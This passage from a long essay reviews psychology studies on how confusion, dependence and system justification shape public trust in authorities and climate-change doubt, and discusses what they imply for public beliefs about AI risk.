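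Shepherd and Kay also told the biofuel students that politicians, advised by scientists, make the final decisions on energy in Canada. Students who had read the difficult text approved of this arrangement more (4.17 against 3.37). That is odd if the results reflect trust in experts, whom the jargon might have brought to mind, rather than a need for comfort. Still, both averages are below 5, the middle of the scale, so even the students who read the difficult text leaned against leaving energy to politicians.

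None of the experiments included a group that read nothing about the issue, so confusion may have raised trust, or a clear explanation may have lowered it by making people feel qualified to criticise. Shepherd and Kay also did not ask how dangerous the energy sources seemed. Most of their questions presupposed that problems might arise and were about whether the agencies could deal with them, which is closer to measuring delegating than minimising. But a student who thought fusion harmless could also have rated the agencies highly.

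### Do people avoid what might disturb their trust?

Shepherd and Kay next asked 163 Americans how hard they found it to understand the management of resources such as oil and coal. Some then read that the United States had about 240 years of recoverable oil left, while others read that it had only 40. All participants rated statements about avoiding the subject, such as "I would rather not know just how bad it is".

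When the shortage was near, people who found the issue complex were keener to avoid it. The link was 0.41, on a scale similar to a correlation. When the shortage was centuries away, the link was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero. Shepherd and Kay take this as a sign that the avoidance is motivated, because a distant shortage gives people little to protect themselves from. However, their argument requires the two links to differ, and the evidence for that is borderline. They report *p* = .05, and their test statistic gives a *p*-value of about .053.

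A study of 197 Americans in early 2011, when the economy was still recovering from a recession, came closer to measuring behaviour. Some participants read a plain account of the economy from a blog, and others read a textbook excerpt that described it as a complex, nonlinear system. Both groups then rated how much they wanted to read various articles based on the titles, believing their ratings would affect which one they might have to read.

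Among people who said the recession affected them directly, those who had read the textbook were less interested than the others in articles with gloomy (*d* = 0.34) or vague (*d* = 0.35) titles, but about as interested in articles with cheerful titles. Shepherd and Kay infer that people were protecting their faith in the government. In an earlier test, 62 other people had rated the gloomy titles as the most likely to challenge the idea that the government could manage the economy.

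But a bewildered person might also skip gloomy articles simply because they are unpleasant to read. The vague titles don't separate the two explanations very well, because the 62 raters thought they were only slightly more challenging to the government than the cheerful ones (3.46 against 3.03 on a 9-point scale). After the textbook passage, the people least affected by the recession were more interested in the gloomy articles, by about as much as the others were less interested (*d* = 0.32). Complexity therefore seems to put people off a subject only when the subject affects them.

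### The whole chain at once

The studies of oil and of article titles did not measure trust in the government. To test all the steps together, Shepherd and Kay gave the two texts about the economy to 58 Canadians in spring 2010. They asked people to tick which of 18 activities, such as growing food or babysitting, they could do to get through the recession, and took fewer ticks to mean more helplessness.

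| Average score | Plain text | Complex text | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding of the economy (1–9) | 4.97 | 4.00 | 0.57 |
| Things they could do themselves (0–18) | 7.23 | 5.07 | 0.74 |
| Dependence on the government (1–9) | 3.64 | 4.83 | 0.66 |
| Trust in the government on the economy (1–9) | 3.66 | 4.94 | 0.75 |
| Wish to avoid the subject (1–7) | 2.40 | 3.12 | 0.72 |

Every measure changed as Shepherd and Kay had predicted, but the change in trust was modest in absolute terms. On average, people who read the plain text distrusted the government's handling of the economy, and people who read the complex text were roughly neutral rather than trusting.

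Shepherd and Kay randomly assigned only the text that people read, so the evidence for the later steps is correlational. People who felt more dependent on the government trusted it more, and those who trusted it more were keener to avoid the subject. Two models that put the steps in other orders fitted the data less well, but 58 people are too few to establish the order of five correlated variables.

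The textbook passage changed trust more than it changed understanding, which is also slightly puzzling. If the passage affected trust by changing understanding, its effect on trust would usually be smaller, because other things affect each step. The difference may be chance, or the single question about understanding may have been too crude to pick up the whole change. The passage may also have raised trust in some other way, for example by making the economy look like a job for professionals.

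Shepherd and Kay also did not show that trust itself comforted people, and this gap matters more for the belief that someone is handling AI risk. Their own evidence for a motive is nearly all about avoidance. People avoided the subject when it was urgent or affected them, and in the last study trust was associated with avoidance only among those who had read the complex text. To support the idea that trust is comforting, Shepherd and Kay rely on earlier research, such as the experiment on students who felt dependent on their university or on the government.

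Shepherd and Kay later returned to avoidance in *When government confidence undermines public involvement in modern disasters* (2014), which deals with the financial crisis and the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They found that people who saw the government as competent and able to act were less inclined to learn about these disasters or get involved. This is the step from believing that the authorities can handle a problem to believing that one need do nothing about it. It may be sensible, since people who think a problem is being handled well have less reason to study it.

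### How much can 48 students show?

The trust experiments were very small, and a short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that Shepherd and Kay divided the 48 students evenly, with 24 in each group. Even if the texts made no difference, the two averages would differ somewhat by luck. Measured in standard deviations, the typical size of this chance variation (the standard error) is

√(1/24 + 1/24) ≈ 0.29.

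For *p* to fall below .05, the observed difference has to be about 2.01 times as large as this, which means a *d* of at least 0.58. If the true effect is 0.61, repeated experiments will give results scattered around 0.61, and only about 54% of them will exceed 0.58. This percentage is called the power of the study. If the true effect is 0.3, the power is about 17%.

In a study of this size, an estimated effect smaller than 0.58 therefore cannot be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, five out of six such studies would miss it, and the rest would estimate it to be at least 1.9 times its real size. The reported 0.61 is barely above the minimum, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect really is.

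The results also look a little too consistent for such small experiments. All three experiments that measured trust found the predicted effect, although the biofuel result was borderline (*p* = .05). If the true effect were 0.61 each time and the groups were equal in size, three experiments this small would all detect it only about 18% of the time. If it were 0.3, they would do so less than 1% of the time.

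In the two student experiments, the *p*-values for trust, dependence and approval of politicians' role were .04, .05, .03 and .04. When an effect is real and a study is big enough to detect it reliably, most *p*-values are below .01. A run of results just under .05 can be luck, particularly as three of these four came from the same students. It could also occur if researchers tried several analyses, stopped collecting data once a result became significant, or did not publish unsuccessful studies. These practices were common before preregistration, usually without any intent to deceive, and there is no direct evidence of them here. The study of the whole chain has stronger results, with *p*-values of about .01 or .02 for everything from helplessness to avoidance.

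A large direct replication would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published one. Shepherd's 2012 thesis, which has the same title as the article, presents seven studies in support of the chain, compared with the article's five. The extra studies help somewhat, though they come from the same research programme. The blog Replication Index cites work by Tyner and colleagues (2026) in which only about half of the significant claims examined in psychology and other fields replicated. Given the small samples and borderline *p*-values, the trust effect is probably no more likely to replicate than those claims were.

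### The failed replication about God

*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) reports a preregistered replication of the older experiment on God, with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The original result was based on nine people per group, so the replication was a much harder test. Kay co-authored the replication, so it is hard to argue that the team misunderstood his experiment.

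The replication of the 2008 paper found no effect. On a 7-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Dutch people who recalled an uncontrollable event averaged 2.55, slightly below the 2.76 for those who recalled a controllable one, although the prediction was that they would score higher. The American averages were 3.37 and 3.20, respectively. After adjusting for how religious people were, the researchers calculated that the Dutch data were about 5 times as likely if the task had no effect as if it had the predicted one, and the American data about 11 times as likely. FORRT's register lists this as the only replication of the 2008 paper and classifies it as a failure.

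The failure bears only indirectly on trust in the government, partly because belief in God is usually deep-rooted, while a student who has just heard of plasma toroid fusion can hardly have a settled opinion about who should manage it. God and the government may also be substitutes. Kay and colleagues (2010) argue in *God or country* that when people's faith in one weakens, they lean more on the other. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that people in the Netherlands, a secular country with a strong welfare system, may look to government or science for a sense of order.

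A further reason is that the memory task did not work. People who recalled an uncontrollable event agreed that they had lacked control over it, but they felt as much in control of their lives as the other participants. Many had written about small pleasures, such as a neighbour quietly paying for dinner. If the task lowered nobody's sense of control, the experiment could not test the effect of lowering it. Shepherd and Kay instead changed how well people understood an issue, and their checks suggest that they succeeded.

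That is only a partial defense of compensatory control theory. If the task does not lower people's sense of control, it is unclear what produced the original result, and other researchers have used the same task to support the theory. A meta-analysis of 55 experiments found that threats to control had a moderate average effect (*r* = 0.24) on various ways of seeking order, from horoscopes to rituals. Hoogeveen and colleagues report that the average fell to 0.19 when van Elk and Lodder corrected an apparent coding error and allowed for unpublished results. Van Elk and Lodder also ran seven experiments and found no evidence that the usual ways of threatening control work.

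Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who felt less control over their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God (a correlation of about −0.14), but they found no such correlation among the Dutch. The American result fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people who believe God controls the world conclude that they have less control themselves.

People who feel they lack control do not always turn to the authorities. In one experiment from *Political change as group-based control*, conducted during an economic crisis, people who had thought about lacking control supported the main traditional opposition party less than people who had thought about having control. Neither group differed reliably from a neutral group. Other researchers have linked low control to conspiracy beliefs, which are hard to combine with trust in the authorities.

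### Powerlessness and legitimacy

Later work on powerlessness further supports the idea that dependence increases trust. *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries* notes a proposal by system justification theorists that people see the system as more legitimate when they feel powerless, not when they have low status. Status is how much respect people get, and power is how much control they have over things of value. A well-paid, respected person can therefore feel powerless over AI.

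*A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (Van der Toorn, Feinberg and colleagues, 2015) reports five studies. In a representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job for money saw their supervisor as more legitimate. Krakovsky (2015), writing for Stanford's business school, describes an experiment in which some people wrote about a time when they had felt powerless and others were put in a powerful frame of mind. Everyone then read facts about inequality, such as the pay gap between men and women, with two explanations for each. The powerless group more often chose the explanation that excused the system, such as that women choose to leave the workforce.

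In the last and most relevant of the five studies, experiencing powerlessness led people to see government authorities as more legitimate than people in a baseline condition did. This baseline comparison, which Shepherd and Kay's experiments lacked, suggests that powerlessness can raise regard for the authorities, not only that power lowers it. But the study again measured perceived legitimacy, not perceived competence.

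In earlier work, van der Toorn, Tom Tyler and John Jost also tested the link between dependence and trust in experiments. On her research page, *The legitimation of inequality*, van der Toorn describes two experiments in which people who depended more on an authority saw it as more legitimate and deferred to it more. They also judged their own outcomes to be better, although everyone received the same ones. If this happens with AI, people who feel dependent on a regulator may judge its record more favorably than others do.

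A small Japanese study did not find the effect of powerlessness. Morinaga, Higashi and colleagues (2019), in *A sense of power and system justification*, found almost no correlation (0.08) between 91 students' overall sense of power and their system justification. When they split the power scale in two, feeling powerful and feeling powerless both went with slightly more system justification, which is hard to interpret. They then had 53 other students recall either influencing someone or being influenced. The two groups' system justification hardly differed (*d* = 0.10). But this experiment was about as small as Shepherd and Kay's, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

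### What the chain predicts about AI

If Shepherd and Kay are right, people should trust the government more with AI risk after reading an explanation they cannot follow than after reading one they can. Researchers could test this by giving two groups texts that describe the same danger as equally serious and differ only in difficulty. A third group would read nothing about AI. All participants would then rate how great the danger would be if nobody managed it and, separately, how well a named agency would manage it. If the theory is right, those who read the difficult text should rate the agency higher. If they only rated the danger as smaller, they would be minimising it, and the result would not support the theory.

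The chain also predicts that trust will rise most among people who come to feel dependent on the agency. People who expect AI to affect them soon should lose interest in gloomy or vague news about it, while people who think of AI as remote might become more curious, as people hardly affected by the recession did.

The prediction could easily fail. Shepherd and Kay told their Canadian students which agencies managed energy, but many people could not name a body that manages AI. If people know of no institution that could plausibly protect them, confusion might only make them more alarmed. An explanation full of jargon might also lead people to think that officials understand AI no better than everyone else.

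Such an experiment would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and nearly 400 per group for an effect of 0.2. If a preregistered study of the larger size found that the difficult text did not raise trust, there would be little reason to use Shepherd and Kay's chain to explain why people think AI risk is under control.

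## Does defending the system lead people to doubt climate change?

System justification is one of many explanations psychologists have offered for why people doubt climate change. Irina Feygina, John Jost and Rachel Goldsmith proposed it in 2010 in *System Justification, the Denial of Global Warming, and the Possibility of "System-Sanctioned Change"*. They argued that anyone who admits the danger also has to admit that the economy and the government let it develop, and that both may have to change. People who want to think well of their society can avoid admitting this by deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

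Doubting climate change is a way of minimising the problem, which is different from delegating it to someone else. The experiments in this field mostly measure how strongly people believe climate change is real and how much they are willing to do about it. They provide very little evidence about whether people trust anyone else to deal with it.

### Threats from outside and from within

Feygina and her colleagues thought that people's response to a threat depends on where it comes from. People can defend the system against an outside attack by confronting it, so they rally. But when the system itself produces the danger, as industrial economies produce greenhouse gases, acknowledging the danger means finding fault with the system, and people may deny it instead. The same motive could therefore lead someone to take terrorism very seriously and climate change hardly at all.

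AI risk comes mostly from within society. Large companies build the models, investors pay for them, governments encourage them and millions of people use them at work. But the same danger can be described as external. A hostile state might use AI as a weapon, and an AI that had escaped human control would resemble an invader, even if a domestic company had made it. If Feygina and her colleagues are right, people who think well of their society should accept a warning about a foreign AI project more readily than an equally serious warning about a domestic one. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same text and changing only the nationality of the company. Some people would react differently simply because they dislike foreigners, so the test would also have to show that the difference was larger among people who scored high on system justification.

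Climate change is an imperfect comparison for AI risk because experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Researchers can call doubt about climate change "denial" because the evidence for climate change is overwhelming, but a low estimate of AI risk is not in itself a sign that someone is defending the system.

People may also doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Kim, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes research on this "solution aversion" by Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, who found that Republicans' doubts about climate change came partly from a belief that the solutions would hurt the American economy. In the same way, someone might doubt AI risk because they do not want AI development to slow down. Their doubt would still be motivated, but by dislike of the remedy rather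 than concern for an institution's reputation. The two motives lead to different predictions. A cheap and painless remedy should remove solution aversion, but the system would be just as much to blame for the danger, so people would still have a reason to defend it.

### Defenders of the system are more sceptical

In the first two of their three studies, Feygina and her colleagues measured people's system justification and their attitudes to the environment. People who justified the system more also denied environmental problems more, and in the second study they reported doing less for the environment. System justification also statistically accounted for the greater denial among conservatives, men and people who identified strongly with their country.

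The last result would fit system justification being the underlying cause, but it would also fit people first becoming conservatives and then picking up both a good opinion of American society and a low opinion of environmentalists from other conservatives.

In *Environmental threat in France*, Labarre and Felonneau (2022) also found that system justification correlated with environmental denial, at 0.27 in one group of French students and 0.19 in another. When they controlled for political orientation, the link remained in the first group but was too weak in the second to distinguish from chance.

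Kim and colleagues found a similar link among 189 Americans who had read nothing about the environment before answering. Participants rated, from 1 to 9, how far they intended to do things such as joining environmental organisations and giving money to them. The estimated average was 4.97 for people one standard deviation below the mean on system justification and 4.21 for people one standard deviation above it, a noticeable but modest difference.

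### Does a threat to the system cause denial?

Labarre and Felonneau also tested the causal claim. In 2019 they showed each of 148 students one of three short videos of natural and man-made landscapes. One video had no text, another had a text about gravity, and the third warned that climate change would force France to change its laws and organisation, and that "the French system will have to be completely restructured". If people protect a threatened system by denying the danger, the warning should have raised both system justification and denial.

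Neither system justification nor denial rose after the warning. System justification averaged 3.50 after the warning, compared with 3.82 after the video with no text and 3.79 after the one about gravity, a small difference in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Denial averaged 2.17 after the warning, compared with 2.20 and 2.48 after the other videos. Political orientation made no detectable difference to how students reacted.

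A second experiment, with 144 students, threatened their own habits instead of the French system. Labarre and Felonneau again reported no reliable effect, but this result is harder to interpret. Denial averaged 2.71 after the warning, 2.05 after the video with no text and 2.50 after the one about gravity, which looks like the predicted pattern. But the paper gives an overall average of 2.62, and three equal-sized groups with those scores would average 2.42, so at least one of the figures may be a misprint.

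Neither experiment is a strong refutation. Each had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the video explained nearly 8% of the variation in scores, equivalent to a *d* of almost 0.6 between two equal groups. Most of the students were left-leaning young women, and Jost's theory predicts weaker reactions from left-wing people. Labarre and Felonneau also did not check whether anyone felt threatened, and a text describing a national upheaval may not alarm students who would welcome one.

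An American experiment by Erin Hennes and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues summarise, gives the causal claim some support. Among people who had read nothing beforehand, those who scored high on system justification remembered information about climate change less accurately. Among people who had first read about a recession in the United States, low scorers' memory of the climate information was worse too. Hennes and colleagues took this to mean that a threat to the economy had led critics of the system to process the information as its defenders normally do. Because the threat was economic, the experiment does not show that a warning about climate change itself makes people defensive.

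There are also reasons to distrust experiments on system justification in general. Sotola and Credé, whose work Kim and colleagues cite, estimated that only 14% of the published simple effects would replicate, and that as many as 60% of the reported effects might be false positives. For interactions, in which the size of an effect depends on something else, they estimated that 19% would replicate. These estimates are based on the statistics in published papers, so the true rates could be rather different. Even so, the estimates make Jost's list of 38 successful threat experiments much less impressive.

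Experiments that made people feel dependent on the system did far better than those using other methods, with an estimated replication rate of 67% and only about 3% false positives. This fits the earlier impression that dependence is one of the better reasons to suspect system justification in beliefs about AI.

### Protecting the American way of life

If people deny environmental problems to defend the system, a message presenting environmental protection as a way to defend it should make them less resistant. Feygina and her colleagues tested this in their third study, with 41 students at New York University.

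All the students first read a passage meant to make them feel dependent on the system. It described how much their well-being depended on their country, covering taxes, jobs, health care and even the chance of a happy marriage. They then read a bland statement that researchers were interested in the environment. The experimental group read two more sentences, which said that being pro-environmental "allows us to protect and preserve the American way of life" and that conserving the country's natural resources was patriotic.

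Without the two sentences, each extra point of system justification was associated with intentions 0.46 points less environmentally friendly, compared with 0.49 points more friendly when the sentences were included. The difference between the two groups' trends was statistically significant (*p* = .03), although neither trend was significant by itself (*p* = .09 and .14). The researchers then gave the students a false explanation of the study and presented seven environmental petitions as if they were unrelated to it. Petition signing followed a similar pattern (*p* = .03).

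Feygina and her colleagues concluded that the message had eliminated the negative effect of system justification, but they based this on only 41 people. Kim and colleagues calculated that a study would need 170 people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the size Feygina's team reported.

In August 2022, Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered replication online with 567 American adults. They used the same passage, the same two sentences and the same questions about intentions, but updated the petitions. They also added a group who read nothing. The original study had no such group, so it could not show whether the passage about dependence had affected people before they reached the message.

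The result for intentions did not replicate. Each extra point of system justification was associated with intentions 0.05 points higher among people who had read only the passage, and 0.11 points higher among those who had also read the patriotic message. Neither figure differed reliably from zero, and the two did not differ reliably from each other (*p* = .67).

The result for petitions did replicate, but in a way that campaigners would not welcome. The table gives the estimated share of people willing to sign at least four of the seven petitions. "Critics" are people one standard deviation below average on system justification, and "defenders" are people one standard deviation above.

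| What people read first | Critics of the system | Defenders of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 40% |
| Passage about dependence | 61% | 35% |
| Passage and patriotic message | 48% | 50% |

Compared with the passage alone, the patriotic message seems to have won over 15 in every 100 defenders and lost 13 in every 100 critics, so its overall effect was close to zero. People who read the message agreed to sign an average of 3.17 petitions, compared with 3.28 for those who read only the passage and 3.31 for those who read nothing.

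Even the gain among defenders is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues analysed the exact number of petitions instead of three broad categories, the message made a reliable difference only to people who scored above 7.48 out of 9 on system justification. The average score was 3.77, so few people scored that high.

People who justified the system more had weaker intentions to help the environment, but only in the group who read nothing. Critics of the system who read nothing had an average intention score of 4.97, compared with 4.30 for critics who read both the passage and the message. Kim and colleagues suggest that the reminder of dependence made critics answer more like defenders, which would agree with the other evidence that dependence makes people defer to the system. However, this suggestion fits only half of the data, because the passage on its own did not reduce the number of petitions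 that critics were willing to sign.

Kim and colleagues may not have given the original finding a fair test. Their online sample leaned left, and the people they counted as defenders of the system scored about 5.4, barely above the middle of the scale. Participants could also see that the petitions were part of the study. And by 2022 Americans had been arguing about climate change for so long that two sentences may no longer have been enough to change anyone's mind. These possibilities are reasons to run another study with more conservatives in it, but they do not restore much confidence in a result from 41 students.

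### The patriotic message in 63 countries

A much larger test came from an international competition between ways of changing attitudes to climate change. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group. One intervention, based on system justification theory, had people read that climate change threatened their country's way of life, including its food, sports and customs. The passage included photographs of cities, landscapes and flags, and ended by calling for patriotic action to protect the country. The control group read an extract from *Great Expectations* (Reynolds, 2024, *Here's why we should frame being green as red, white, and blue*).

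*Effects of System-Sanctioned Framing on Climate Awareness and Environmental Action* (Mason, Vlasceanu and Jost, 2024) reports that this message increased belief in climate change, support for environmental policies and willingness to share climate information on social media in a large, representative American sample. It had these effects on both the left and the right. The effects across all 63 countries were in the same direction but small.

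Sources differ on how small the effect was. According to Kim and colleagues, the message raised belief by 0.85 points and policy support by 0.74 points, both on scales from 0 to 100, and raised the share of people willing to post the information by 5.81 percentage points. Reynolds, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives increases of about 7%, 3% and 14% worldwide and 18%, 12% and 13% in the United States. The worldwide figures cannot be percentage points, because the largest increases from any of the 11 interventions in the same data were only 2.3 points for belief, 2.6 for policy support and 12.1 for sharing. Reynolds's figures may be on another scale, so the figures Kim and colleagues quote are safer to use.

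The message's effect was therefore roughly a third as large as the best intervention's for belief and about half as large for sharing. This may be partly because belief in climate change averaged 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for improvement.

Participants could have real trees planted by working through pages of tedious number puzzles, but none of the interventions led people to plant more than the control group did. Vlasceanu and colleagues noticed that longer interventions left people with less patience for the puzzles. When they adjusted for this in an exploratory analysis, the system justification message and four other interventions did increase tree planting. But a reanalysis by some of the same researchers, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that the message increased support for policies only among liberals and made conservatives plant fewer trees.

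Mason and colleagues interpret the American results as evidence that campaigners can use system justification to promote change. The results are good evidence that the message shifted opinions in the United States, but weaker evidence of why. Feygina and her colleagues had predicted that such a message would work mainly on people inclined to defend the system. In the United States, those people are more often on the right, yet the message worked on the left as well. The control group read about Pip and Miss Havisham, so perhaps any vivid passage about climate change would have had a similar effect.

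The content of the message suggests another explanation, based on Feygina's own distinction. The students in 2010 read that protecting the environment was patriotic, while the people in 2024 read that climate change was endangering their country's food, sports and customs. This makes the danger look like an attack from outside, and people may have rallied against it. If so, the message did not overcome anyone's reluctance to criticise the system, because people could accept it without doing so.

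Mason and colleagues found that the message was moderately successful in Brazil, France and Israel but backfired in Germany, Belgium and Russia. With three outcomes in 63 countries, however, there are 189 possible comparisons, and about nine of those would look statistically significant by chance even if the message had no effect anywhere. The results for individual countries are therefore best treated as suggestions for further research, even when they are easy to explain, as when an appeal to patriotism misfires in Germany.

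### Frightening messages and the just world

People might also deny climate change to protect a belief in a just world. Feinberg and Willer (2011), in *Apocalypse Soon?*, proposed this as one reason belief in global warming had stalled or fallen in the United States while the scientific evidence grew. Predictions of disaster imply that innocent people, including children not yet born, will suffer for what others have done. Someone who needs to see the world as just, orderly and stable may find it easier to doubt the predictions.

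In their first experiment, 97 students each read a dire message about global warming that either offered solutions or offered none. Among students with a strong belief in a just world, the message with solutions reduced scepticism and the one without them increased it. Students with a weak belief did not show this pattern.

Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which Feinberg and Willer tried to change people's belief in a just world. They asked 45 people online to unscramble sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences such as "Often, justice will not prevail". Everyone also saw frightening material about global warming. Those who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences were 29% more sceptical about climate change than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their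 carbon emissions. These percentages presumably compare the groups' average ratings, not the share of people who changed their minds.

With 45 people in two groups, only a *d* of about 0.6 or more could reach statistical significance, much as in Shepherd and Kay's experiments on confusion and trust. Nobody in the second experiment saw a gentler message, so it could not show that the frightening material mattered. Thinking about justice might have made people more sceptical even without it.

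Both messages in Feinberg and Willer's first experiment were dire, and they differed in whether the problem seemed solvable. The results therefore support offering people a solution more than playing down the danger, although Feinberg and Willer suggested that less dire messages might work better, and journalists and campaigners have often repeated that advice. The distinction matters for AI, where a solution usually means that some expert or official will do something. Readers who accept a danger after learning that scientists can fix it may have gone from minimising the danger to leaving it to others, and Feinberg and Willer would have counted them simply as less sceptical.

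Willer himself came to doubt the findings. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), he, Feinberg and their co-authors called the original studies underpowered and pointed out that public opinion had since changed. They proposed several replications with 6,860 people in total, about 48 times as many as in the two original experiments. They do not seem to have published results under that title, but several of them later ran an even larger study.

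### The ten most-cited messages

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten climate messages that researchers had cited most, in one study of 13,544 Americans. Nature Climate Change accepted the plan in August 2023 based on its methods, so the journal could not later reject the paper for having dull results, and the researchers had no reason to look for exciting ones.

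Before the main study, the team ran five replication studies of three highly cited strategies, with 3,216 people, and found only limited evidence that any of the three persuaded people. The ten messages in the main study did somewhat better. Six significantly changed several of the attitudes that the team had chosen in advance, by 1 to 4 percentage points. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

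Jost, Feinberg, Willer, Campbell and Kay all co-wrote the paper, so some of their own messages were probably among the ten. But the abstract doesn't name the messages or give separate results for them, so it doesn't show whether Feygina's patriotic sentences or Feinberg and Willer's dire warnings worked. If either was among the ten, its average effect on those attitudes was probably no more than about 4 points, far less than the original experiments suggested.

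According to ScienceUpFirst's *a registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most cited climate messages*, the most successful message told people that scientists agree about the human causes of climate change and warned them about fake debates designed to hide that agreement. A message about protecting the purity of American land also did well. It somewhat resembles Feygina's sentence about conserving the country's natural resources, but an appeal to purity could move people who have no particular wish to defend the American system.

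The finding about political parties is more useful here than the ranking. Voelkel and colleagues found that the messages persuaded Democrats and Republicans about equally, contrary to theories that predict larger effects on the audience a message is designed for. This counts against the idea that patriotic messages work by reassuring defenders of the system, but it doesn't refute it, because party is only a rough guide to system justification and an even rougher guide to belief in a just world. For instance, in the replication by Kim and colleagues, system justification affected how people responded to the petitions, but political orientation did not.

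The lack of any effect on donations fits a wider pattern. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in the title of their paper, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, after correcting for researchers' tendency to publish successes and not failures. There is little sign that short messages change what people do when acting takes money or effort, though they can change what people tell a researcher.

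### Which parts of the theory survive?

The strongest evidence is a correlation. Several teams have found that people in the United States and France who think well of their society worry a little less about the environment. Politics may explain some of this, but the correlation is probably real.

There is much weaker evidence that people doubt climate change *because* they want to defend the system. The most direct test, in France, did not clearly support this claim. The experiment on memory supports it more, but many results in that field may not replicate.

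Patriotic messages, the proposed remedy, can shift American opinion slightly, but this is little evidence of what causes the doubt. The messages might persuade people whose doubts had nothing to do with patriotism, or fail to persuade people whose doubts were related to it.

For AI, the correlation supports only a modest prediction that people who think well of their society will give somewhat lower estimates of the danger from unmanaged AI. A survey to test this would have to ask about both AI and system justification, and control for political views and knowledge of AI. Showing that the motive to defend the system lowers these estimates would also require an experiment that blamed AI risk on the system for some readers and on an outsider for others.

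## Does news that leaders are acting make the public less willing to act?

People who accept that climate change is a problem but leave it to the authorities may relax when governments appear to be dealing with it. The United Nations climate summit in Paris in December 2015 was a good chance to look for this reaction, because it received heavy press coverage and ended in a global agreement.

Brüggemann, De Silva-Schmidt and colleagues surveyed the same 1,121 Germans two weeks before, during and four weeks after a UN climate summit (*The Appeasement Effect of a UN Climate Summit on the German Public*, 2017). They concluded that the summit had calmed people slightly instead of mobilising them.

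| Share of Germans who | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find climate change personally important | 67% | 67% | 65% |
| Believe a global climate agreement is effective | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| Want Germany to play a leading role | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| Would like to act politically, e.g. through petitions | 28% | 24% | 27% |
| Would like to choose climate-friendly food | 49% | 46% | 51% |
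| Would like to travel in climate-friendly ways | 47% | 45% | 47% |

People considered climate change about as important as before, so there is no sign that they were minimising it. Their confidence in a global agreement rose slightly, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. Even after the summit, only 30% agreed that such an agreement would be effective. Support for German leadership fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

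Brüggemann and colleagues suggest that people were satisfied with the deal and inferred that they need not do more themselves. The timing does not fit this explanation very well. Support for German leadership and willingness to act politically both fell during the summit, before there was a deal. Confidence in a global agreement rose mostly afterwards, when willingness to act politically was recovering. If seeing so many leaders gather had been enough to reassure people, their confidence should have risen during the summit too. The paper also compares averages for the whole sample, so it does not show whether the people who became more confident were the ones who became less willing to act.

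Support for German leadership may also have fallen for a less worrying reason. About 85% of respondents thought emerging economies had a responsibility to act. Someone who sees nearly every country promise to do its part may reasonably feel less need for Germany to go first.

The study's largest weakness is that it had no comparison group, such as people in a country where the summit got little coverage. Other events in Germany that winter could have moved opinion by a few points. For example, the arrival of hundreds of thousands of refugees may have made some Germans tired of taking the lead. About a quarter of the respondents noticed no coverage of the summit in the media they were asked about, but people who miss the news probably differ in other ways from those who follow it.

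The same research group surveyed the German public again at later summits. In *Public opinion at a tipping point*, Mahl, Brüggemann and colleagues (2020) compared surveys from the 2015, 2018 and 2019 summits and found large increases in active engagement with climate change. They declared the appeasement effect over and credited heat waves, scientists' warnings and climate activism. But a 2025 paper added data from the 2021 and 2023 summits, and according to the group's own summary of it in Climate Matters' *Study of the Month*, engagement peaked in 2019. By 2023, the share of outright deniers had doubled from 4% in 2015 to 8%, and people seemed more hesitant to discuss climate change.

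These follow-ups do not directly test the appeasement effect, because they compare different years rather than the weeks before and after a summit. The German public could have become much more active between 2015 and 2019 and still have relaxed a little after each summit. But the follow-ups do suggest that a few years of protests and hot summers changed public opinion much more than the Paris summit did.

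### Randomly assigned news about a summit

Unlike the German study, Bakaki and Bernauer's *Do Global Climate Summits Influence Public Awareness and Policy Preferences* had a comparison group. They ran an experiment during the 2014 summit in Lima with 1,192 Americans recruited online. Some participants twice received a short text with good news about the negotiations. The second text reported considerable progress and said that world leaders seemed likely to reach an agreement and that many experts were optimistic. Other participants received texts saying that the talks were getting nowhere, and a control group received nothing.

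Both kinds of news raised awareness of climate change by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Neither changed people's views on policy, which the researchers measured by asking, for example, whether people would pay $30 more a month for energy. The good news had an estimated effect of 1 point on these views, with a standard error of 2, so the data are hard to reconcile with a true effect of more than about 5 points in either direction.

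This counts against the idea that good news from a summit makes people much less supportive of climate policy. It doesn't rule out a shift as small as the one in Germany, and Bakaki and Bernauer did not ask whether people would sign petitions or pressure politicians. The control group could also follow the real summit in the news, which would make any effect of the texts look smaller.

The tone of the coverage may still affect what people believe. *Success or Failure?* (2024) combines an analysis of Swedish news about the 2021 Glasgow climate summit with repeated surveys of Swedish citizens. People judged whether the summit had succeeded as soon as it ended, and the news influenced that judgment most when negotiators settled the final agreement. Small effects on people's general beliefs about climate change remained several weeks later. A summit may therefore reassure the public in one country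 and alarm it in another, depending on how journalists judge the result.

### Messages of progress

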